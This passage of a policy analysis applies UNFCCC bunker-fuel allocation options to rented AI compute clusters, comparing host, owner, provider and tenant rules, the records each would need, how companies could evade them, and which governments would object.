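A third set of estimates attributes compute to the tenant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. It relies mainly on the power capacity they disclose, along with financial filings and analysts' estimates. All five are American or have American parents, so the estimates do not cover the capacity Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia.

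None of these estimates gives the host country, owner and tenant of the same chips. *AI Chip Owners* omits location, although Epoch AI notes that large American cloud companies often build data centres abroad and that Chinese companies can rent capacity outside China. Governments could combine customer records with data on where the chips are, but they would need cloud providers to cooperate or a law requiring providers to report both.

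## The allocation options applied to a rented AI cluster

Suppose a data centre in country A holds 100,000 AI chips. A company in country B owns the chips, and a cloud provider based in country C runs them and rents them out. The provider has three tenants. A firm in country D, whose parent company is in country E, uses 60 per cent of the rented time. A firm in C uses 25 per cent and a firm in A uses the other 15 per cent.

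A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the cluster could supply 876 million chip-hours. If the tenants run the chips 80 per cent of the time, they use 700.8 million chip-hours.

The UNFCCC secretariat wrote the options for fuel, so the table's mappings to chips are inferences from the options' wording. None comes from a government proposal.

| Million chip-hours | A (host) | B (owner) | C (provider) | D (largest tenant) | E (its parent) | No country |
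|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: separate account | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700.8 |
| Option 3: place of supply | 700.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 4: chip owner | 0 | 700.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 4: provider | 0 | 0 | 700.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 5: half to host, half to tenant | 402.96 | 0 | 87.6 | 210.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 6: where jobs are sent from | 105.12 | 0 | 175.2 | 420.48 | 0 | 0 |
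| Option 7: tenant's parent | 105.12 | 0 | 175.2 | 0 | 420.48 | 0 |
| Option 8: national territory | 700.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option 2 is not in the table because its result depends on how much other computing capacity each country has. If countries shared the 700.8 million chip-hours in proportion to that capacity, a country with 2 per cent of the world's total would count 14 million, even if it had no connection with the cluster. The United States, which has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, would count about 526 million.

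### The host country: Options 3 and 8

Option 8 failed for aircraft and ships because so much of their fuel burns on or over the high seas. Data centres stand on some country's territory, so the same rule would cover nearly all computing. The exceptions would be chips in orbit or on a ship in international waters.

Option 3 gives the same result if the "sale" takes place where the provider supplies the computing. The chips run in A, so the computing is then sold and carried out in the same country, whereas a ship can buy fuel in Rotterdam and burn it outside Dutch waters.

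"Sale" could also mean two other things. It could follow EU value-added tax rules, which generally treat a service sold to a foreign business as supplied in the customer's country. This would give D, C and A the same figures as Option 6. Or it could mean the sale of the chips, in which case the chip seller's country would count them. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI computing sovereignty"), by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, separates three things: the amount of AI computing capacity on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. These correspond roughly to Option 8, the owner version of Option 4 and the chip-sale reading of Option 3.

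Governments would learn little about who uses the computing if they counted it by chip vendor. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a report on the Oxford research, describes AI infrastructure as powered almost entirely by a single chip maker, so one country would count nearly everything. Unlike fuel, a chip can also be used for years. If the seller's country counted it only in the year of sale, the cluster would disappear from the accounts while it was still running.

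Traded electricity is a closer precedent for a rented cluster than bunker fuel, because a power station stays in one country while its customers are in another. In 1996 the UNFCCC secretariat considered two rules for traded electricity, including the "generator option", under which the exporting country counts all the emissions. This option needs no negotiation with the importer and uses data the exporter already has. However, the importer counts no emissions for the imported power it uses, and the exporter may find its own target harder to meet. Country A could object to counting the cluster's emissions for the same reason.

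The secretariat's other rule was the "bilateral agreement option", under which the exporter subtracts the emissions and the importer adds them, using agreed figures. If A and D made such an agreement for the cluster, A would subtract 420.48 million chip-hours and D would add them. If only A made its adjustment, neither country would count these hours, and if only D did, both would. The secretariat also asked how to treat trade between more than two countries, which would matter here because the cluster has ties to five.

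### The owner or the provider: Option 4

Two versions of Option 4 assign the whole cluster to B or to C. The third, by country of registration, has no exact counterpart because chips are not registered to countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which chip owners or data-centre operators would list the chips they own and the chips' locations. But this would be one central registry for all members, so an owner could not choose between national registries as a shipowner can.

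The choice between owner and provider matters if B's company only finances the hardware. The company collects payments from the provider and may not know who the tenants are, while the provider decides which tenants to accept, sees their accounts and can end their access. The UNFCCC secretariat thought that a ship owner's country had more influence than the manager's, but for rented chips the provider's country probably has more influence than the owner's.

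Data on who operates data centres show how much an operator rule could change the allocation. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of their investment value, which the paper uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. For projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56 per cent.

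The researchers combined this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity stands in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The US government could therefore claim some legal authority over about 76 per cent of the world's capacity. Richardson and colleagues present this figure as a measure of legal reach. It would be too high as an allocation under Option 4 if foreign companies operate some of the capacity inside the United States, since their home countries would count that part.

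The figure could also be too low, because the researchers found no operator for 36 per cent of the investment value. American companies operated about 75 per cent of the remainder. If they also operated 75 per cent of the unidentified part, the total would be about 89 per cent. The data end in 2024, and the researchers warn that information on Chinese projects is particularly poor. Still, an operator rule would clearly assign much more of the emissions to the United States than a host rule would, and less to the countries where American companies run data centres.

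They counted a company as an operator if it either ran the data centre or provided the cloud service. A treaty would need to be more exact, because these can be two companies from different countries.

A rule can also combine ownership and location. The AI Diffusion Rule would have barred some trusted companies from placing more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside a list of approved countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have counted the chips of a company's parents and subsidiaries as well as its own. If the owner in B had 300,000 identical chips worldwide and A was not on the list, the cluster alone would have exceeded the limit, with 33 per cent of the owner's computing power.

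### The tenant: Options 5, 6 and 7

Option 5 allocates emissions by the route of the ship or aircraft. The closest equivalent for a rented cluster is the connection between the data centre and its direct customer, so the host and the customer's country each count half. Country A counts half of the hours used by the firms in D and C, and all of the hours used by its own firm, because it is both the host and the customer's country.

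The equal split is weakly justified. A ship burns fuel along the whole route between two ports, but the computing takes place entirely in A. Only data travels between the countries, and the amount of data is a poor measure of how much computing the tenant uses. A training run may need one large upload and then occupy thousands of chips for months.

Option 6 follows passengers and cargo from the start of their journey to its end. For computing, this could mean following a job from the place where someone sends it. The results usually return there, so the job starts and ends in the same country, passing through the data centre on the way. On this reading, D counts all 420.48 million chip-hours of its firm's use. If governments regarded the data centre as the destination and split each job equally, Option 6 would give the same figures as Option 5 for these three tenants.

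It is also unclear who counts as the sender of a job. If the firm in D runs a chatbot, its customers send the questions. Suppose half of the firm's chip-hours go to answering customers in other countries. If the customer counts as the sender, 210.24 million chip-hours move from D's total to the totals of those countries, possibly more than a hundred of them.

Options 5 and 6 differ most when a reseller or a second data centre is involved. In one case, the firm in D rents through a reseller in country F. In another, it rents directly, but the provider runs a quarter of the firm's jobs at another data centre in F.

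| Million chip-hours | A | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 5, direct rental | 402.96 | 87.6 | 210.24 | 0 |
| Option 5, reseller in F | 402.96 | 87.6 | 0 | 210.24 |
| Option 5, second data centre in F | 350.4 | 87.6 | 210.24 | 52.56 |
| Option 6, all three cases | 105.12 | 175.2 | 420.48 | 0 |

If D's firm rents through a reseller, Option 5 assigns D nothing, although the firm does the same work. Governments could correct this by tracing the rental through the reseller to the final customer, but they would then need much of the information that Option 6 requires.

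For Option 7, the closest equivalent of a passenger's country of origin is the country of the tenant's ultimate parent company, so D's hours move to E. The other two tenants have no foreign parent, so their figures stay the same.

US export controls already use this test for both buying and renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its November 2026 rule on renting brings remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. If E were a restricted country, supplying advanced chips for the firm in D would require a licence even if D were not restricted. But the rule only determines who needs a licence, and does not add the chips to any country's total.

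### A separate account: Option 1

Under Option 1, A would report the cluster in an international account, and no country would count it towards a limit. Reporting the whole cluster there would treat its computing as international just because the owner is foreign. But in aviation, a domestic flight counts in the national total even when a foreign company owns the aircraft. If governments followed that precedent, A would count its own firm's 105.12 million chip-hours in its national total, and only the other 595.68 million would go into the international account.

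A separate account would create a large gap in a treaty with national caps. Suppose two countries have reached their caps. Each installs another 100,000 chips on its territory and rents them to companies in the other. Both stay within their caps, but the world has 200,000 more chips. To close the gap, governments would have to cap the separate account too, and someone would have to decide who may use it.

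### Counting installed chips or counting use

A treaty could limit the chips that exist or the work they do. *How to Catch a GPU* similarly distinguishes thresholds for total computing, measured in operations, from thresholds for processing speed, measured in operations per second. If the cluster's chips were H100s, it could perform about 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> 16-bit operations per second. In a year of 700.8 million chip-hours, it could perform at most about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Real workloads would perform fewer because chips rarely run at full speed.

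The options based on the host, owner or provider work for either kind of limit, since one country counts all 100,000 chips or all their hours. The options based on the tenant need a way to convert a rental into a number of chips. The next table gives two ways, assuming each tenant reserves chips in proportion to its use.

| | Chips reserved | Chips' worth of use over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Firm in D | 60,000 | 48,000 |
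| Firm in C | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Firm in A | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| Idle | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If the treaty counts only the compute that is used, idle capacity equivalent to 20,000 chips goes uncounted. The UNFCCC secretariat faced a similar question about electricity lost during transmission. Idle chips matter more than lost electricity because the tenant could start using them at short notice.

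A yearly total also doesn't show how much capacity a tenant has at one time. A firm that rents 20,000 chips all year and a firm that rents all 100,000 for 73 days both use about 140 million chip-hours if they run the chips 80 per cent of the time. The second firm has five times the capacity during its rental and could finish a large training run much sooner.

Chip-hours are also a rough unit because some chips are faster than others. Suppose half the chips are twice as fast as the rest, and the firm in D reserves all 50,000 fast chips and 10,000 slow ones. It has 60 per cent of the chips but 73 per cent of the computing power.

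*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts installed chips by territory. Each country would have 120 days to find the large clusters in its jurisdiction and move them into declared facilities. It would then give at least 14 days' notice of any transfer of chips. One reason for gathering the chips in known places is to limit "breakout", in which a country races to build superintelligence before others can stop it. Limiting breakout is a reason to count idle chips, and probably to count chips where they are located, because the host country could seize a foreign company's chips in a crisis.

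The US rule of November 2026 is also closer to a limit on capacity than on use, because its threshold depends on how much processing performance the restricted customers can access. If the cluster's chips were H100s, the 60,000 that the firm in D reserves would provide about 79 times the threshold performance.

Governments could collect both kinds of figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that states share limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs in their jurisdiction. The data-centre figures would show installed capacity, and the job figures would give some idea of its use.

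### Who holds the records

A host rule for installed chips needs the simplest records. Country A can require a declaration from the data centre, check it against the site's power connection and send inspectors. The proposed chip registry would also hold much of the information needed for an owner rule. For a provider rule, governments would have to find out who runs each site. Public information is not enough, since Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects they studied.

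The tenant options require records that neither the chip registry nor the host's declaration would contain. For Option 5, the provider's customer list and bills would be enough. Option 6 requires knowing where each job comes from, but the provider's logs may show only the address of the last server that relayed it. Option 7 requires the customer list and the ownership records of every tenant.

The importing country is in a better position with rented compute than with electricity. The secretariat saw no obvious way for a country importing electricity to estimate the emissions by itself, because the country did not know which power stations had supplied the power. Country D can ask its own firm for the bills. If the two governments exchange figures and find that D's firm reported 420 million chip-hours while the provider reported selling it 300 million, they know that something is wrong.

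In January 2026, the US government began requiring some of this information for chip exports to China and Macau. According to the Federal Register, an exporter applying for a licence must list the remote users who are located in any of seven countries or Macau, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. This covers the information needed for both Options 6 and 7, but only for those places. The list goes to the government of the exporting country, which might not be one of the five in the example.

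### How companies could avoid each rule

Ships avoid a fuel-sale rule by tankering (carrying extra fuel bought in another country) and a flag rule by changing registers. The next table lists the equivalent moves for rented computing. Each changes which country counts the chip-hours without reducing the world's total.

| Rule | How to avoid it | Counterpart in transport | Chip-hours that move (millions) |
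|---|---|---|---|
| Options 3 and 8: host | Run the jobs of D's firm in country F | Tankering | 420.48 from A to F |
| Option 4: owner | Sell the chips to a company in F and lease them back | Changing flag | 700.8 from B to F |
| Option 4: provider | Run the cluster through a subsidiary in F | Changing flag or moving the company | 700.8 from C to F |
| Option 5: host and tenant | Rent through a reseller in F | Adding a port call | 210.24 from D to F |
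| Option 6: sender | Send the jobs through a server in F | Starting the trip at a foreign airport | 420.48 from D to F |
| Option 7: parent | Sell control of D's firm to a company in F | Moving the head office | 420.48 from E to F |

Moving a training job to another country is easier than tankering in one respect. An aircraft burns more fuel to carry extra fuel, but moving the job costs little extra if the data are already there. However, the company needs free chips at the other site. If there are none, it has to wait or build more, so a host rule is harder to avoid when chips are scarce.

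A host rule that counts installed chips is even harder to avoid once the cluster exists. With eight chips in each server, the owner would have to ship 12,500 servers out of A, and under the draft treaty A would have to announce the transfer in advance. Companies would more likely build their next cluster in another country. If they chose F and F had not joined the treaty, no cap would cover that cluster, much as no national total would have covered fuel sold in Singapore in 1996.

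Option 6 is probably the easiest to avoid. The firm in D could rent one small server in F and send all its jobs through it. The cluster's logs would then show F as the origin of 420.48 million chip-hours, although nobody in F used the results. Option 7 is the hardest for a company to avoid honestly, because the company's owners would have to give up control or move the head office. They might instead hide who owns the company.

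The US rule already covers access that a data centre provides "directly or indirectly", so a reseller in between does not remove the need for a licence.

The rule's threshold may leave a gap because it applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, 7,000 in total, and stay below the threshold of about 758 at every site. It could not easily train one large model across the sites, but it could use them to run finished models, since each site can run a model by itself.

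### Whether the country can control the use

Country A has the most direct physical control. It can refuse a building permit, cut off the power or close the site. But these measures affect all three tenants, and A may not know which jobs are running. It would need the provider's help to stop only the firm in D.

Country C can order its provider to reject a customer or hand over records. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records, verify AI companies' commitments and enforce rules on computing use. They note that the United States and China have laws requiring their companies to comply with government requests for data, wherever it is stored. They also warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control. Whether C could enforce an order in A would depend on its enforcement powers, its agreements with A and the company's cooperation.

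B's control is weaker if its company is only an investor. B's government might forbid a new lease or force a sale, but neither would quickly stop a particular training run.

D can regulate its firm directly, for example by banning certain kinds of training or requiring a licence for them. E can regulate the parent, which can give orders to its subsidiary, and this works well when the parent owns the whole firm. If the parent owns 51 per cent and investors in other countries own the rest, Option 7 still assigns all the hours to E, although E may have less influence over the firm.

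Host countries do not always consider a data centre's location sufficient for control. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers, with different requirements for European ownership and location. The most sensitive work would in effect be closed to non-EU providers. This suggests the EU sees a foreign provider as a limit on its control, even when the data centre is on its territory.

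A country could therefore count the cluster without being able to direct it. The host can at least stop the activity, whereas port states sold fuel to ships that then left, so a host rule is more reasonable for computing than allocation by fuel sale was for shipping. A provider rule allows more precise control, but two governments may give the provider conflicting orders.

### Who would object

Whether a country objects to having a cluster allocated to it depends on what the allocation entails. Countries would want the chips allocated elsewhere if they counted toward a national cap, but might want the allocation if it gave them authority over the cluster. The United States, for example, would probably oppose an operator rule that counted its companies' foreign data centres toward an American cap, but welcome one that let it decide who may use them.

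A host rule with a cap would be hardest on small countries with large data centres. If A's cap were 150,000 chips, the cluster would take up two thirds of it, although A's own firm uses only 15 per cent of the rented time. A might then refuse new foreign clusters or charge for using its allowance. Tenants' countries would have little reason to object to the rule, because they could use computing abroad without counting it.

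Country C would have the clearest objection to a provider rule, because it would count the whole cluster even though its own firm uses only a quarter. Host countries might also object, because their claim over data centres on their soil would weaken. Richardson and colleagues write that India and the European Commission treat domestic data centres as important for sovereignty.

Option 5 gives the host some relief, but both A and D could still object, D because A earns money from the cluster and A because D gets the results. Options 6 and 7 move the burden to the countries that want the computing, which many hosts would consider fair. Companies would resist these options because inspectors would need to see customer lists or job logs. D and E would also disagree about which should count a subsidiary that employs people in D and takes orders from E.

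The US AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chips by country. According to Morrison Foerster, the US government gave it up amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The protests suggest that friendly host countries would fight over their share of a cap even if they agreed that one was needed, though a negotiated treaty might meet less resistance than a rule made by one government.
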